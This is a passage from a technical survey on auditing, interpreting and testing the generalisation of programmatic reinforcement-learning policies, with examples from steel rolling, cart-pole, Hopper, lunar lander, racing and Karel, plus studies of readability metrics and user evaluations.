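The best program gets a higher reward but breaks the mill's limits 13 times instead of 4. The reward probably encourages this, because one component gives up to 10 points for using the mill's capacity and subtracts up to 5 for exceeding it, so good programs work close to the limit. A mask on thickness cannot prevent these violations, because the same reduction may need different forces at different temperatures and speeds. A shield could, but only with a reliable upper bound on the force and torque of each pass.

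### Auditing 174 programs

To check more programs than people could read, Siboni and colleagues built an automatic audit with five layers:

1. Inspect the code for forbidden commands, unprotected divisions and missing outputs.
2. Work out the range of every output from the ranges of the inputs.
3. State eleven requirements about rolling, such as "never make the slab thinner than the target".
4. Use Z3 to prove or refute these requirements for all permitted inputs.
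5. Run the program on 207 test inputs to check whatever Z3 could not.

The audit takes about 0.05 seconds per program. The researchers applied it to 174 programs, 18 from the search that found the best one and 156 from a later series of searches.

| Requirement | Proved | Refuted by Z3 | Left to the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never roll below the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
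| Respect the mill's limit on each reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never request a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove more from a thicker slab | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Wait longer if the grains are smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Roll more slowly if the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Adjust the speed to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

Z3 proves the first three requirements for all 174 programs by showing that every action the mask allows satisfies them. The mask is the same for every program, so the proofs are mainly about the mask and give little information about the individual programs. The guarantee holds as long as the mask stays in force, but a plant that installed one of the programs without it would lose the guarantee.

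The audit can also show an engineer what the search failed to learn. In the last row, more than half of the programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs. This is not dangerous in itself, but it means the search had not learned to use one of its three controls.

The audit itself had errors. Z3 checks a translation of the program, and an early version of the translator kept old values for variables whose new values it could not work out. As a result, the audit wrongly reported a proof that 63 programs, including the best one, remove more from a thicker slab. For the best program, the translation had a reduction of zero in every state. The check on waiting times compared a fixed formula with itself, so all 174 programs passed. After the correction, 98 did. Two mismatches between the audit's masks and the simulator's also raised false alarms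 about 22 programs. Siboni and colleagues found these faults only because they ran the audit on so many programs, and they conclude that such tools need tests too.

### Safe but stuck

The best program passed the audit without an error. The researchers then gave it 42 unfamiliar jobs, with thicker slabs, thinner targets and different mills. It failed to finish five, while the hand-written program failed to finish two.

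One of the five jobs was to roll a slab from 100 millimetres down to 2. The program got it to 5.400015 millimetres, which left 3.400015 to remove. The mask works in steps of 0.1 and allowed a reduction of 3.4. The program's rule for the final pass applies only if the amount left to remove is within the allowed reduction, and here it was 0.000015 millimetres over. A different rule applied instead and chose a reduction of 0.5 millimetres. The simulator ignores reductions of less than 1 millimetre, so the slab stayed the same and the program repeated that choice until the episode ended.

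None of the eleven requirements could detect this. They forbid the program to remove too much and ask for sensible responses to changing conditions, but none requires it to get anywhere. Doing nothing satisfies all three safety requirements perfectly. Siboni and colleagues propose the missing one:

If at least 1 millimetre remains and the mask allows a reduction of 1 millimetre, remove at least 1 millimetre.

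The audit covered targets only down to 5 millimetres, so it excluded the 2-millimetre target, but the fault also exists within the audited range. With a target of 5 millimetres, the program removes 2.0 millimetres from a 7.00-millimetre slab but requests a cut of only 0.7 millimetres from a 7.05-millimetre slab, a request the simulator would again ignore. The 207 tests had missed this case too. It breaks the rule about thicker slabs, which the faulty translator had appeared to prove.

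The new requirement would have exposed the stall, but it does not guarantee that a job finishes. At 1 millimetre per pass, rolling a slab from 100 millimetres to 10 takes 90 passes, but the program has only 25. To guarantee completion, a requirement would have to compare the remaining thickness with the number of passes left.

Siboni and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing the fault in advance. For each new job, they simulated four programs that do well on different kinds of jobs and used the best result. Four programs from the original search finished 41 of the 42 unfamiliar jobs, and four from the later series finished all of them. The remedy needs a simulator that reproduces the fault, but a real mill might round its measurements differently.

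## Testing whether the learned programs are readable and general

The steel-rolling program that stalled was ordinary Python, but the researchers found its fault only when they ran it on new jobs. People may be able to read every line of a policy and still not know what it will do, so researchers have to test whether people understand the policy as well as measure its return.

### What a reader can predict

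Compare the two-term cart-pole policy with the evolved equation for one motor of the Hopper, the one-legged jumper:

force = 10 × angle + angular velocity

action 3 = sin(sin(s₇) − sin(s₈) − s₁₀ × (s₁ − log(|s₈ × s₃| + 0.0001) − 5.86))

From the first, a reader can work out the force in any state and also see how each variable affects it.

A reader can also work out the Hopper's action in any single state with a calculator, but this reveals little about how the action changes across states. Suppose s₁ and s₇ are 0, s₃ is 1 and s₁₀ is 0.5. Raising s₈ from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the action from 0.58 to 0.99, but raising it further to 0.5 lowers the action to 0.86. If s₁₀ is −0.5 instead, raising s₈ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the action from −0.60 to −0.95.

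Learned Hopper equations can also contain a secant inside an exponential, which is worse. The secant is 1 divided by the cosine, so exp(sec(x)) is about 1.4 million at x = 1.5 and nearly zero at x = 1.6.

Size is the simplest measure of readability, but expressions of similar size can differ in how easy they are to understand. If every operator, variable and constant counts as one part, the cart-pole equation has 5 parts and the Hopper equation has 20, which seems a fair ranking. The condition in DiPRL's cart-pole program, which compares a weighted sum of the four state variables with zero, has 19 parts. It is still much easier to understand than the Hopper equation, because the signs of its weights show which way each variable pushes the cart.

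### Timing a computer instead of a person

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements a computer can take. They copied neural policies into roughly 40,000 smaller ones: linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums, and small neural networks. For each policy, they measured how long a computer takes to choose an action, as a substitute for the effort of working out the action by hand. They also measured the program's size in bytes, as a substitute for the effort of reading all of it. A large tree can be quick to use but long to read, because each decision follows only one path through it.

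Standard software hides most of the calculation in library functions, and policies of the same type then got nearly the same scores whatever their size. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that spells out every step. Their printed example, for the mountain car, computes three scores and chooses the action with the highest:

left = 0.969 × position − 30.83 × velocity + 0.575

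no push = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63

right = −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

Subtracting the first line from the third shows that "right" beats "left" when

velocity > 0.044 × position + 0.013

At the bottom of the valley, where the position is about −0.5, this threshold is −0.009. The policy is therefore close to the familiar rule of pushing in the direction of motion, but a reader needs some algebra to see this.

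Trees were easier to understand than networks when measured by time, but networks were sometimes easier when measured by size. Kohler and colleagues count both results in favour of their method. The first agrees with user studies in which people found trees easier than equations, and the second agrees with Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. But this agreement is weak evidence if opposite rankings can both count as confirmation. The user studies also concerned classifiers, not controllers.

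Both measures ignore things that matter to people. A computer can evaluate a sine almost instantly, but a person needs a calculator. Shortening "angular velocity" to "s3" makes the file smaller, so the program is scored as easier to read even though the new name no longer tells the reader what the variable means.

The measurements are still useful for comparing policies of the same kind. Kohler and colleagues took the best policy of each type for each task and ran it for 100 new episodes. The best compromise was a small network on the lunar lander and a tree on Pong. On the lander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. None of the copies solved Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe the state.

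### How much reward a smaller tree costs

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) measured a tree's readability by its number of leaves, the end points that specify an action. They copied neural policies for ten tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, then made the trees smaller.

Copying alone lowered the score sharply on two tasks. The half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 points against its teacher's 8,898, and the tree for a two-legged walker scored 1,815 against 3,917. The mountain-car tree scored almost as well as its teacher, but it grew to as many as 340 leaves for a task that a single test of the velocity can solve.

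Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of pruning. One cuts the tree at a fixed depth, and another removes branches in which nearly all the recorded examples have the same action. The third, which they found best on most tasks, uses the tree's behaviour:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action.
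3. Run the smaller tree. If its reward has fallen too far, put the batch back, split it in half and try each half separately.
4. Repeat until no more nodes can go.

The lowest acceptable reward at each step is

R_min = min(max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), R_original − Δ)

where Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step and Φ is an absolute floor. Suppose the original tree scores 236, Δ is 12 and Φ is 118. If the previous tree scored 200, the next one needs at least 188. Small losses can therefore add up over many steps until the reward reaches the floor.

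The table shows selected steps for the lunar lander with continuous engine control. The neural teacher scored about 262.

| Leaves | Reward | Lost compared with the full tree | Share of the teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | – | 90% |
| 769 | 231 | 6 | 88% |
| 654 | 219 | 18 | 83% |
| 126 | 164 | 73 | 62% |
| 116 | 138 | 99 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 | 30 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 | 51 | 70% |

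Cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered its score by only 30 points, but the tree with 116 leaves did much worse than the one with 32. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes removes branches that had overfitted. Luck may also contribute, because the rewards vary widely (reported spreads are 91 to 165 points) and the search tests many trees. Running the 32-leaf tree on new episodes, as Kohler and colleagues did with their best policies, would show how much of its score is luck.

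Counting visits is a good way to find conditions that never have any effect, such as most of those in *BASIL*'s mountain-car list. But a branch that handles a rare emergency also gets few visits. The reward check protects it only if the emergency occurs during the test episodes.

Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that they did not test readability with human readers, and that people may find a larger tree with clear variables easier to read than a smaller one without them.

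### One language model explains, another rebuilds

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, let a language model take the place of the reader. Their LINT score (for "LLM-based interpretability") uses GPT-4 in three roles:

1. An explainer reads the program and describes it in everyday language. Its instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line explanations but allow numbers.
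2. A verifier looks for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer has to try again.
3. A reconstructor sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and writes five programs.
4. A test compares the behaviour of each new program with that of the original. The best of the five results is the score.

Bashir and colleagues first tried ten C programs for tasks such as listing prime numbers. The ordinary versions all scored 1, and deliberately obscure versions from a programming contest all scored 0. But these are textbook tasks, so once the explanation names the task, the reconstructor can write the program from memory.

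Policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game about collecting resources and building armies, are a harder test. Bashir and colleagues added lines of code that have no effect to 20 learned policies and ten written by people. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original, and how often it got the same result against ten opponents.

| Version | Learned, same action | Learned, same result | Human-written, same action | Human-written, same result |
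|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 84% | 98% | 95% |
| Some useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% | 92% | 84% |
| More useless lines | 73.2% | 49% | 85% | 80% |

In the learned policies, 23 lines were enough to make the explanation practically worthless, since another policy picked at random from the same 20 chose the same action 73.3% of the time and got the same result 61.5% of the time. This finding is relevant, at least with GPT-4 as the reader, because evolved programs often contain useless code.

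The experiment does not show that LINT can compare ordinary programs of different kinds, such as an equation and a tree. An explainer could put the Hopper equation into words ("take the sine of sensor 7, subtract the sine of sensor 8"), and the verifier might accept this because it looks for programming terms. The reconstructor would then rebuild the equation perfectly, even if neither model could explain how the robot moves.

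A mistake in the explanation can also go undetected. In the example that Bashir and colleagues print, the original program makes units attack enemies within range. According to the explanation, units that cannot train a worker stay idle, but the rebuilt program contains the attack command and behaves like the original. A person who relied on the explanation would misunderstand the policy.

Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of a game than the people meant to learn from the program, or less knowledge than they do of an unusual programming language. The score also depends on the model, because a newer one may disregard the useless lines, which would raise the score without making the program any easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard.

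### Asking people

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gave 50 people a decision tree copied from a neural policy for Ms. Pac-Man. The participants worked out which action the tree would choose in four situations and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and none of them has a known meaning. One path through the tree reads "if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, take action 7". People can follow this rule by comparing numbers, without knowing whether it concerns a ghost, a wall or a pellet, so a correct answer doesn't show that they understand how the agent plays.

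The published materials are also inconsistent. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the first test in the printed tree uses feature 13, so nobody could follow that tree with those values. The printed tree is cut to three levels, while the game scores come from the full tree. Since every participant saw the same kind of policy, the trust ratings cannot show whether people trust a tree more than an equation or a network.

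Qian and colleagues also copied policies for the lunar lander, where the variables are physical quantities such as vertical speed, so those trees would have made a better test of understanding. The lander results also show that scores based on matching actions can be misleading. One tree chose the same action as its neural teacher in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the teacher's return. A logistic regression matched the teacher in fewer states, 73%, but earned 198% of its return.

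Asking people whether they understand a program is even less reliable. The 20 students who read the MLES programs said they understood them, but their answers don't show whether they would have noticed a safety override with the wrong sign.

A more demanding test is whether people can use what they read. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns chess tactics as logical rules, in the form a player might use to describe a fork (one piece attacking two others). They want these strategies to measurably improve a player's game, but their experiments tested how well the rules imitate beginners' moves. They leave the test with players to future work.

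### Do programs cope better with new situations?

Hein and colleagues' equations lost less performance than their neural policy when tested outside the world model. Verma and colleagues' racing programs also performed better than neural policies on unfamiliar tracks.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* attributes the racing result to the programs' lower speed. To test this, its researchers changed β in the neural policy's reward:

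β × speed along the track − sideways speed − speed × distance from the centre line

Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 makes speed less valuable compared with staying in the middle. The last column shows how many of the cautious networks could complete each track.

| Track | Program (NDPS) | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
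| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | all 4 |

Networks can learn to drive on new tracks, but the comparison leaves out most of the cautious networks because they never learned to finish their training track. Across all runs, only a third of the networks trained on G-Track-1 could drive G-Track-2, compared with all three programs.

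Speed does not fully explain why the programs transfer better either. On G-Track-1, the programs were 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks and still transferred more reliably. However, a later result from Verma and colleagues fits the speed explanation. PROPEL's trees lap faster than its programs and transfer less well to new tracks, although both do better than the neural policy. Training the programs to drive as fast as the original network would test the speed explanation directly. The 2025 study predicts that they would then crash too, but its experiments changed only the networks.

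The second dispute concerns Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. LEAPS, which searches a learned map of possible programs, was trained on 8-by-8 or 12-by-12 grids, and its programs then ran on 100-by-100 grids. The original comparison included a neural policy that saw the whole grid, while the programs could sense only the robot's immediate surroundings. The 2025 study gave a simple network the same limited view plus the robot's last action, without which a robot on a staircase could not tell whether it was going up or down.

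| Task | LEAPS, small → large grid | Network that sees the whole grid | Simple network with limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

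The evidence against the original claim is strong. With suitable inputs, the network matched the programs on two tasks and beat them on two more, and both the network and the programs failed to harvest large grids. A limited view makes general rules such as "follow the right-hand wall" easier to find, and the programs' language had given them that view from the start.

The results are mixed for a car that has to leave a parking space. The gap between the neighbouring cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The programs' average success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in the test, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. However, two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 test positions, while none of the 15 networks did. The 2025 study reports finding no neural policy that reliably handles the smaller gap.

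The study also proposes a task that should favour programs, a maze with wide open spaces where following a wall does not work. A language model wrote a program that scored 1.00 on grids of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, while a neural policy with memory scored about 0.1 on both. The program was breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all nearby cells before more distant ones. The program assumes the agent can jump between parts of the maze, so the comparison has the same kind of flaw that the study criticises in earlier work. The result also comes from a single run of the program search, which the study describes as a proof of concept.

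In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the study, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues state more clearly that a method generalises if its policies can express a general solution and its search can find one. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) In the racing and grid tasks, both programs and networks could express such a solution, but training the networks to reach it required different inputs or rewards. They conclude that neural policies "can match or exceed" programs on the three older benchmarks.

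Both sides qualify their claims. Verma and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their programs' performance on new tracks left much room for improvement. According to the 2025 study, programs tend to be easier to interpret and verify, and should generalise better on tasks that need data structures such as stacks and queues, which networks struggle to learn.

### What experts have done with readable policies

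People who read a policy should be able to find its mistakes, correct them and decide whether to use it. The published examples mostly show researchers doing this with their own programs. For example, Baugh and colleagues edited the rules for their corridor. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that people can explain and edit its tree programs. Someone who designed the language and the task has a large advantage over an engineer seeing the program for the first time.

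Factory scheduling would be a good place to involve such engineers. *Scheduling That Speaks* argues that operators need to understand a decision before they can trust it, and says that users can check and edit its programs. But its stated contributions are a language, a search method, a theoretical analysis and benchmark results, with no test of whether users understand the programs. A test with factory planners might have shown that the name "machine load balance" is misleading.

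There is similarly little evidence about approval. Hein and colleagues measured return and complexity, but not whether engineers accepted their controllers. Bashir and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no systematic evaluation of how interpretable programmatic policies are. They suggest the reason is cost, since participants have to understand both programming and the application. In 2026, Krishnan and colleagues still found that researchers had paid far more attention to how to learn strategies than to whether players understand them.

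The faulty programs in the literature would be useful for a study with experts. One group of engineers could receive the commented lunar-lander program with the reversed side engines, a second group the same program without comments, and a third group a neural policy with the same fault and the usual importance maps. The researchers would record who finds the fault, how long it takes, and how much the engineers' corrections increase the return. Some of the policies should have no fault, because otherwise an engineer could catch every mistake by rejecting every policy.
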